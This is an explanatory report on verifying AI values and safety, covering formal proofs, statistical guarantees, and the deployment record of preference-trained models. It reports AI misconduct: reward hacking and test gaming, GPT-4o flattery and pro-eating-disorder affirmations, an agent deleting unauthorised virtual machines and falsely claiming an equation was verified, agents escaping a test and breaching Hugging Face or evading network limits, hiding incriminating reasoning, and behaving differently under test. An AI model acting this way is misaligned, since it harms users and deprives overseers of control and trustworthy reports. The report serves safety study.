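### A driving test for values

A learned goal has no such answer to check it against. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Daniel Brown and co-authors study how a person could verify an agent's goal with as few questions as possible. They compare this to a driving test.

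Suppose a delivery robot can take 20 minutes and break nothing, take 12 minutes and break one item, or take 9 minutes and break two. Its owner would accept a delay of up to 10 minutes to save each item, so she wants the slowest route. If the robot would accept a delay of up to r minutes per item, it picks the route with the lowest of the totals 20, 12 + r and 9 + 2r. The slowest route beats the 12-minute route when r is above 8 and the 9-minute route when r is above 5.5. It is therefore enough to ask whether the robot would accept a delay of more than 8 minutes to save an item.

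A robot with r = 9 passes and makes the right choice, although its goal differs from its owner's. In another environment, where breaking one item saved 9.5 minutes, this robot would break it and its owner would not. Brown and his co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can cover infinitely many environments. In the example, the questions would have to determine that r is exactly 10.

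In the exact version of the test, the owner knows her own reward, the robot's reward depends on the same features as hers, and the robot acts optimally on the reward its answers reveal. The last condition is the hardest to meet with a language model. When METR asked o3 whether its cheating fitted the user's intention, o3 answered correctly every time, but its answers did not predict its behaviour.

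### Guarantees relative to data

If the owner cannot state her reward, an agent has to infer it from her actions or choices. Bayesian methods sample many possible rewards in proportion to their probability given the data, and use the samples to evaluate a plan. Suppose an agent draws 1,000 rewards. Plan A is worth 12 under 920 of them and −30 under the other 80. Plan B is worth 7 under all of them. Plan A has the higher average, 8.64, but its lowest 5 per cent of values are all −30. The agent can say with 95 per cent probability that plan B is worth at least 7, but at the same probability it can only say that plan A is worth at least −30.

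In 2018, Brown and Scott Niekum developed bounds of this kind for learning from demonstrations. Two years later, they and their co-authors made the method fast enough for Atari games by first reducing the screen to a few learned features, which let them sample 100,000 reward functions in five minutes on a laptop. The bounds also helped detect reward hacking.

The 95 per cent is a probability conditional on the demonstrations or comparisons, the prior, and an assumed pattern of human error. It doesn't mean that 95 per cent of such plans turn out well. If the features leave out broken vases, none of the 100,000 rewards will penalise breaking one. If only 40 of the 1,000 rewards had rated plan A as bad, its 95 per cent bound would have been 12.

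Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and co-authors described in *Science* in 2019, make a different kind of promise. The user defines an undesirable outcome and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns an unsafe solution with probability at most δ. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm divides the data into two parts and uses the first to find a promising solution.
2. It uses the second part to calculate an upper limit on how often the solution produces the undesirable outcome.
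3. If the limit is acceptable, it returns the solution. Otherwise it reports that it has found none.

One simple upper limit, for n independent cases of which a share h are harmful, is

$$h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 2,000 cases and δ at 5 per cent, the second term is 2.7 percentage points. If the user will tolerate harm in 5 per cent of cases, a system passes if it caused harm in 2 per cent of the test cases and fails if it caused harm in 3 per cent. The promise covers one attempt, so a developer who tests 20 unsafe systems, each with fresh data, may have a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one.

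In 2025, Yaswanth Chittepu and co-authors, including Niekum and Thomas, applied this idea to RLHF. They trained one model on people's judgements of helpfulness and another, the cost model, on their judgements of harm. They then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a deliberately strict limit. Finally, they used separate data to test whether they could be confident that its average cost met the real limit. The experiments used three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so this guarantee, unlike most of those above, has been applied to practical language models.

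The guarantee is narrower than safety. It relies on costs assigned by a cost model, and training against a learned score can exploit its errors. The limit also applies only to the average cost. If 99 per cent of answers have a cost of −1 and 1 per cent have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. The guarantee also assumes, as conformal prediction does, that future requests resemble those in the test.

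Human judges could replace the cost model in the final test, and the limit could apply to the share of seriously harmful answers. The guarantee would then depend on the judges instead of a learned score. The test would also cost more. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is seriously harmful, the judges would have to read about 30,000 answers and find no serious harm in any.

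### The certified reward learner

Li (2025) claims to go further and join preference learning to machine-checked proof. *From Axioms to Algorithms* uses Lean to formalise John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem about preferences between lotteries, such as a coin toss between tea and coffee. If a person's preferences satisfy four consistency conditions, each outcome has a utility such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Li writes that the work enables "certified reward learning with mathematically rigorous safety guarantees".

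Some of the printed code proves what it should. For example, one theorem shows that an agent that ranks lotteries by average utility will not change its ranking of two lotteries when both are mixed with the same third one. The code on alignment and reward learning does not prove what it should.

Li defines an aligned AI system partly by a safety constraint, which requires that for every lottery with any risk of catastrophe, there is some lottery that the system ranks at least as high. But every lottery ranks as high as itself, so the constraint excludes nothing, and a system that seeks catastrophe would satisfy it.

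A second requirement is meant to make the system respect human preferences, but it reverses them if we read them in the same direction as the paper's other preferences. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee. Then whenever she considers coffee at least as good as some other option, she considers tea at least as good as that option too. Under the definition, the system must then rank coffee at least as high as tea.

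The central claim about reward learning is that a reward model fitted to suitable data can compare any two lotteries and never ranks lotteries in a circle. The printed code declares this claim as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The code also counts a dataset as having sufficient coverage if it contains a single comparison. The function that should construct a person's utilities from her preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome.

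The axiom is also false as printed, because the code lets a user replace the rule by which a reward model ranks lotteries. The user could supply a model that ranks tea above coffee and cannot compare anything else. This model fits a dataset containing only that comparison, so the axiom implies that it can compare everything. Lean can derive any statement from this contradiction.

If the user keeps the normal rule, which ranks lotteries by average utility, the claim is true whatever the data, because averages are numbers and numbers can always be put in order. A reward model that gives tea a utility of 1, coffee 0 and poison 50 agrees with the dataset and is coherent. Proving that it is coherent would not show that it is the right reward. To rule it out, the dataset would need at least one comparison that involves poison.

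## Machine-checked proofs written by AI: the record so far

Researchers can still prove only simple facts about neural networks, but proofs about ordinary software now take far less work because language models write them.

### Why verified software was rare

The usual benchmark for verified software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do). *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes it as about 8,700 lines of C with a machine-checked proof that the code behaves exactly as specified for every input. Gerwin Klein and his co-developers reported in 2009 that the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. At that rate an expert verifies about 435 lines of code a year, and a web browser with 20 million lines would take 46,000 person-years. The compiler CompCert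 took less effort, about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), but only a few specialists could do such work.

Proofs also need continuing work, because a change to the code can break them. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, and Inc. Russia reports that Apple's specialists have to be cautious about updates because the audits take so long.

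### How language models changed the cost

Writing proofs suits language models because their mistakes do little harm. A checker rejects a wrong proof and usually points to the step that failed, so the model can try again. Baldur, an early system developed with Google, wrote whole proofs and sent the checker's error messages back to the language model. Together with an older tool called Thor, it proved nearly 66 per cent of the theorems in a test set, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024).

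General coding agents then began to do the same work. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at Galois, a company that specialises in verification, was surprised to find that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps independently, though it still needed him as a project manager. In the first tests on Verina, a set of programming tasks in Lean, the best model in 2025 completed only 3.6 per cent of the proofs. Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its agent Aleph had scored 100 per cent and that Verina's developers had confirmed this. The gap between these scores overstates how much the underlying models improved, because the earlier models had one attempt per task, while an agent can revise a failed proof.

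Estimates of the savings come mostly from people who build or sell these tools. According to Inc. Russia, one university team's system verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months. Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a Rocq proof that every transaction its software accepts can pay its fees. It now thinks that coding agents could do more than 95 per cent of that proof, but this is a guess.

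### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The largest project on widely used software is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

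A fuzz test is a small program that calls a library with huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. It defines which function to call, how to call it and what counts as a failure, so it contains most of a specification. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements that, under listed conditions, no input can cause a crash.

RBC-Ukraine's *Hidden errors in software* reports that the proofs covered 239 entry points, which are functions that other programs can call. The proofs came to about 180 million lines in total, and a typical one was about 600,000 lines long. Rocq checked each proof against its specification, so nobody had to read them.

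The researchers chose compiled code because compilers introduce errors, as the Csmith tests described earlier showed, and a proof about source code doesn't cover them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that programs in many languages compile to the same machine instructions, so one mathematical model of the processor can replace a separate model of each language.

The work exposed hundreds of bugs, some of which had survived years of testing. In one decompression routine, a counter could fall below zero. Many programs store such counters as unsigned 32-bit integers, which cannot be negative, so subtracting 1 from 0 gives 4,294,967,295. A program that relies on the counter may then write outside its own memory, which an attacker can exploit. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which a fuzzer is unlikely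 to try. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

Anthropic states that verified software can still have bugs, because each proof covers only specified properties, inputs and assumptions. The programs were single-threaded, so the proofs don't cover errors that arise when two parts of a program run at once. They were compiled for RISC-V processors, but most phones and computers use other kinds, so they run different machine code from what Claude verified. The proofs also rely on mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and Keles warns that both models need checking.

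The property is much weaker than the one proved for seL4. An image decoder could return a black square for every photograph without ever crashing. Keles therefore wants people to name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified".

Tests of other verified software show why this wording matters. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of lean-zip, a compression program verified in Lean. The verified code had no memory errors. Both bugs were in code the proofs didn't cover, one in an unverified archive reader and the other in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. CompCert had the same pattern of errors. Succinct, a cryptography company, announced in October 2025 that it was working with another firm to verify all the core components of its system SP1 Hypercube. Gunton later described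 gaps in that verification that were unknown when the work was done.

### Mathematics by the million lines

AI systems have also produced large proofs in pure mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected translating it into Lean to take years. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had translated it in 11 days, working largely autonomously. Dozens of agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded only after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

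That proof was already known. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he found with Claude's help. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released about 17 million lines of Lean because a printed version would be too long for anyone to check. The non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that in the same period the company Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields.

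| Proof | Main author | Checker | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | People | Rocq | 42,000 |
| seL4 | People | Isabelle | 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI | Lean | 13 million |
| Stacks Project | AI | Lean | 16 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | AI with a mathematician | Lean | 17 million |
| Crash freedom in 123 libraries | AI | Rocq | 180 million |

Length is a poor measure of a proof's difficulty, since AI systems can write long-winded proofs. But the proofs are now too long for people to double-check the details.

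### Guarding against a faulty checker

Lean's reliability depends on its kernel, a small program that checks every step of a proof against a few basic rules. Even many errors in the other parts of Lean, which help to write proofs, do no harm because the kernel rechecks what those parts produce. For the same reason, the author of a proof doesn't have to be honest or competent.

A kernel bug is much more serious because it could let through any statement, as the faulty axiom in Li's code did. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions that a kernel bug in the summer of 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Mereja gives no technical details and is a weak source, so the episode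 is better evidence that such bugs are possible than of how often they occur.

The main protection is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in the others, though a mistake in the rules they all implement would affect every kernel. Lean can also list every axiom a proof depends on. Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem uses only the three standard axioms. The same check would have shown that Li's central claim was an assumption. A program called a comparator confirms that the statement proved is the one intended. For Fermat's theorem, it confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics.

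Checkers that do not work from a small kernel have a worse record. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes an Anthropic study from December 2026 that found more than 100 bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier, described earlier. The study also found several dozen faults in the part of the Rust compiler meant to rule out certain memory errors.

### Checkers in training

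Developers also use checkers to train models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces RLHF's reward model with a program that checks whether an output is correct. For proofs, the language model tries many times to prove a statement, the checker scores accepted attempts 1 and the rest 0, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. If the model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts, 64 attempts give it a 73 per cent chance of at least one success to learn from. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, writes that AI systems learn to write better Lean through this kind of trial and error.

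This avoids the usual cause of over-optimisation, because a sound checker never accepts a false proof, however hard developers train against it. Tests, another common source of verifiable rewards, offer much less protection. The lookup-table "compiler" described at the start passed nearly all its visible tests, but no sound checker would have accepted a proof that it was correct.

If the checker has a bug, training may well teach a model to exploit it, because an exploit that passes every time earns fifty times as much reward as honest attempts that succeed 2 per cent of the time. Keles notes that when mathematicians discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider the possibility that a language model has exploited a kernel bug.

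A model that writes both the statement and the proof can cheat more easily. Suppose it has to verify a sorting program that sometimes loses an item. It can't prove that the output contains all the original items in order, but it can prove that the output is in order, and the checker will accept that proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Developers can prevent this by fixing the statement in advance, provided it's the right statement.

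### The right statement

Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and a mathematician can easily confirm that the Lean version means the same thing. Few programs can be described so briefly. For example, before a prover can start work on a queue that several programs share, the developers must decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived and what happens if the computer runs out of memory.

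Language models often make mistakes when translating mathematics into formal statements. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI system had to translate a deliberately false step into Lean. The step was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, Lean could read 89.5 per cent of the graduate-level statements an agent wrote, but only 60.5 per cent of the statements were faithful to the original.

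Descriptions of existing software have the same problem. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the database Etcd, it returned essentially a textbook version of the method Etcd uses. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Descriptions by leading language models scored close to 100 per cent for correct syntax and about 46 per cent for agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but these figures come from other researchers.

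The project on 123 libraries avoided much of this difficulty by working directly on machine code and taking its specifications from existing tests, but those specifications cover little of what the libraries are for. Researchers at Northwestern University tested a similar standard, whether a patch stops a crash, by having coding agents repair 112 real security bugs. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that the newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time, but passed the tests written by the software's maintainers only about 61 per cent of the time. One kind of patch for the language PHP stopped a crash by returning an error for any unusual input, including inputs that PHP is supposed to handle, and a proof that PHP doesn't crash would not reveal this fault.

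Anthropic's December study gives the clearest evidence that finding the right rule is harder than checking it. Researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is meant to follow but may not crash. They asked the model to write informal correctness proofs, arguments in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and to use any gaps in them to find inputs that trigger a bug. The model found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out the rule from the code, and all 21 when it was told the rule. With ordinary code review, the figures were 11 without being told the rule and 20 with it.

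Part of this improvement probably came from narrowing the search, because the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke. A developer who has to write every rule for a large program doesn't get that hint. The sample is also small, and 17 of the 21 bugs came from two projects. Some models had memorized older bugs from their training data, but that would help with or without the rule, so it doesn't easily explain the improvement.

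Newer models are better at guessing the rule a program should follow. In code review without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may come from models remembering the bugs, but on the nine that no model recalled, the number found still rose from 0 to 1 to 5. Writing specifications may therefore become easier when a program's purpose is apparent from its code, but a model still has to ask users when only they know what they want.

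People also find this part of the work difficult. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to verify a cryptographic paper. The company's engineers found it harder to write the definitions and statements that readers must trust than to obtain the proofs. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications could give developers a false sense of security.

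### What this does for alignment

Proofs that take little effort to produce are most useful for alignment because they let people accept work from an AI system they don't trust. Suppose a company worries that its coding agent might hide a back door in a program. If the company's own engineers write the specification and a sound checker accepts the proof, the program meets the specification whatever the agent intended. If the agent also writes the specification, the company still has to trust the agent. The specification must also rule out back doors, and a proof that the program never crashes doesn't do that.

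Developers could also verify the software around a model, such as the sandbox that confines an agent or the shutdown module that Carey proposed. Eliminating memory errors from a sandbox removes one way for an agent to break out, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing access its developers deliberately gave it.

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, applies proof to another part of this surrounding system. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it produces a cryptographic proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply. Safety evaluators could use it to confirm that the model a company offers to the public is the one they tested. The developers tried it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and is far larger than any network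 in the verification competitions. This was possible because the proof checks only that the computer carried out the model's arithmetic correctly, not that the reply is honest.

Producing such a proof takes about 72 times as much computing per processor as generating the reply normally, so a company could afford it only for spot checks. Proving one reply in 1,000 would raise its computing costs by about 7 per cent. Anthropic used Lean to prove that one of the two programs for checking these proofs is sound. The Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand.

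None of these proofs concerns what a model is trying to do. Verifiable rewards could even widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can check about their goals. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including improving AI. Developers cannot test in this way whether a model has the goals they intended, so they have to train for it with human judgements and reward models.

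## Preference-trained models in public use: the record so far

By April 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, which OpenAI trains partly on people's preferences. Preference learning has a much longer record in public use than proofs written by AI. Most of this record comes from the developers, who know far more about their models than anyone else but choose what to publish.

### How developers use preferences now

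InstructGPT, the 2022 model described earlier, learned mainly from one reward model fitted to contractors' rankings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a procedure that uses several reward signals. The company first trains a model to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. It then applies reinforcement learning, rewarding answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for being liked by users, and for following the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The choice of signals and their weights affects how the trained model behaves.

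Written principles also let developers replace some human judges with AI. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer. A reward model then learns from these choices as if people had made them. In the original version, the AI judged only harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. AI judges cost less than human ones, and outsiders can read and criticise the principles. But if the judge misreads a principle, it will probably repeat the mistake in thousands of comparisons.

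Developers now use more training signals alongside human comparisons than they did in 2022, though it is hard to say how much of the training still relies on those comparisons. Verifiable rewards have partly replaced them in maths and code, where a program can check the answer. OpenAI's 2025 account gives no weights for its signals. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) attributed the model's better alignment to changes at many stages, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. A released model's good or bad behaviour is therefore evidence about the whole training process, and only indirectly about preference learning.

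### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of preference learning in public use is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press to rate answers.

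The new version of ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

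Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of two changes shifts the balance by 0.6 points towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.4, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Training can then magnify this small difference, as in the earlier example of sycophancy.

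Before OpenAI released the update, its standard test sets gave generally good results. Its safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the company's expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured it. The company released the update because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

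The A/B test was a particularly weak check for flattery. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings, so a high score was likely whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

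OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and user ratings were good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an early trial for volunteers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting feedback. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick rating, but it still measures approval, and a user may be satisfied for years with advice that has harmed her.

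### What one case can establish about cause

The update almost certainly caused the change in behaviour, since the sycophancy arrived with it and OpenAI found the restored version more balanced. It is less clear which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a second account later the same week, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes had combined to cause the shift, and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified it. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

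Separating these causes would require training a version of the model with each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes, and neither account describes such an experiment. The explanation is plausible because the experiments described earlier found that human choices can reward agreement over truth. But OpenAI's account does not show that the thumbs-up signal alone would have caused the problem, or that removing it alone would have solved it.

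The case also provides little evidence about how common such failures are. This one was discovered within days because the behaviour was obvious and affected many people. Users might never notice an update that made a model slightly too agreeable about, say, tax advice.

### Sycophancy, false claims and "I don't know"

Developers say that later models are less sycophantic. OpenAI claimed significant advances in minimising sycophancy when it released GPT-5. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on both sycophancy and false claims, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, a term that suggests the opposite fault of discouraging users without good reason. A model that moved in that direction would score better on a test that counted only flattery.

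Most of the available figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (soundtech2, 2026) gives several of these figures. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the independent figures below, which come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security and safety.

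| Measure | Model | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a false premise in a question | Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.2% | Anthropic |
| Same | Claude Mythos | 80% | Anthropic |
| Gives incorrect information, with web access | GPT-5.2 | up to 5.8% | OpenAI |
| Same, without web access | GPT-5.2 | up to 10.9% | OpenAI |
| Games a test instead of doing the task | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
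| Same | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Gray Swan |
| Same | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Gray Swan |
| Same | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Gray Swan |

The first four rows cover models that their developers have since replaced. Their results also depend heavily on the measure. Opus 4.7 has a headline "honesty rate" of 92 per cent, but it left more than a fifth of false premises unchallenged. Gray Swan's figures are newer and cover rival companies on the same 25 scenarios, but they measure reward hacking, not sycophancy.

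OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a more realistic test. The company took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used another model to look for misbehaviour, partly by reading the new model's written reasoning. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its uncertainty 10 per cent less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented the work it had completed about 30 per cent less often.

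These are modest improvements, and the first may be due to chance. OpenAI accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm for each kind of behaviour and did not correct for having checked several. When it tested the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations removes some of this error, but not necessarily all.

The same card reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged mistake much less often. If GPT-5.5 wrote some of the flagged answers, the test is biased against it, because OpenAI chose those conversations for the mistakes in them. The test also leaves out errors that users didn't notice.

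An error rate alone also doesn't show whether a model abstains when it should. Suppose two models each give wrong answers to 6 per cent of questions. The first answers every question and gets 94 per cent right. The second answers only 12 per cent and gets half of those wrong, so its answers are far less reliable even though it abstains far more often. To show this difference, published results would need to include the share of questions a model declines and its accuracy on the rest. The best evidence of this kind is still the test by Kalai and colleagues described earlier, in which four leading models from late 2025 answered too often when wrong answers carried a stated penalty.

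A calibration curve would be even more informative because it plots how often a model is right at each level of confidence. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, but it is unclear whether any developer publishes them for its current models. The GPT-5.6 card's section on hallucinations has only the two measures from flagged conversations. According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview counts calibration as part of honesty and describes it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. This is a sensible aim, but a model can express doubt more often without becoming better calibrated.

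### Staying within authorised limits

People increasingly use language models as agents. A user who delegates a task wants the agent to finish it using only means she has allowed, but she often sees just its final report. Ratings of chatbot answers hardly address this problem.

In OpenAI's simulations of its employees' coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded what users had authorised more often than GPT-5.5 did, though OpenAI says the absolute rates were low. In one real case, an employee allowed it to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. In another, it wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false.

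OpenAI claimed a large improvement two months later. After some of its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was also flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

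Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports, however, that in simulated tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. Both results can be correct, because a model may learn to respect limits in situations like those its developers thought of and still ignore them elsewhere. Flags may also have fallen because misbehaviour became harder to detect. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

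On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

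Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within limits. To see why, suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task, which it does 60 per cent of the time if it respects its limits and 90 per cent if it ignores them. Graders notice one violation in ten and subtract 2. Ignoring the limits then earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for respecting them, so training favours it. The penalty has to exceed 3 to reverse this. But if graders sometimes punish actions that the user did allow, such a large penalty may teach the agent to give up at the first obstacle.

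OpenAI had not established the cause when it shelved the model, and planned to investigate. The case is good evidence that the model's training, which included human approval, did not make it obey limits, but not that human approval was to blame. Pressure to complete tasks may have mattered more.

OpenAI found the problem by running the model on test tasks. None of the three press accounts mentions a proof or a calibrated estimate of uncertainty. The company blocked a launch over the model's behaviour, which suggests that the 2025 promise had some effect.

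OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so OpenAI had evidently not fully solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that an agent that rarely cheats on a task may still give an incomplete account of it.

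Developers can enforce some limits without relying on a model's goals. During the same autumn, an OpenAI agent meant to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company paused training of its most capable models, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. But developers can't use a network barrier, even a formally verified one, to determine whether an employee who named three virtual machines would mind losing three others.

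### Why wide use is limited evidence

People keep using these models and can change a model's tone or habits with a few written instructions. For ordinary requests, where users can see whether they got what they asked for, this is strong evidence that preference learning makes models useful and easy to steer.

The record is much weaker evidence about situations that nobody rated in training. If a dangerous kind of request comes up once in a million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one, but a service with a billion conversations a month will receive about 1,000 in that time. A model's behaviour in these cases depends on how it generalises from the answers people did rate, and many different goals fit the same ratings, as the theorems on human choices showed.

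The record is harder to interpret because developers decide which tests to run, which results to feature and which models to release. They do publish unflattering results, as in the GPT-5.6 card, but outsiders cannot tell how many others they leave out. Gray Swan avoids part of this problem by paying for its public assessments itself and keeping control of its conclusions. A customer who read only the cards of the companies that did well could miss the rates above 50 per cent for two widely available models.

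OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good score may not predict how it behaves with users. Independent testers face this problem too, and more openness would not remove it.

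## Proposals for guaranteed safety, and what experts think of them

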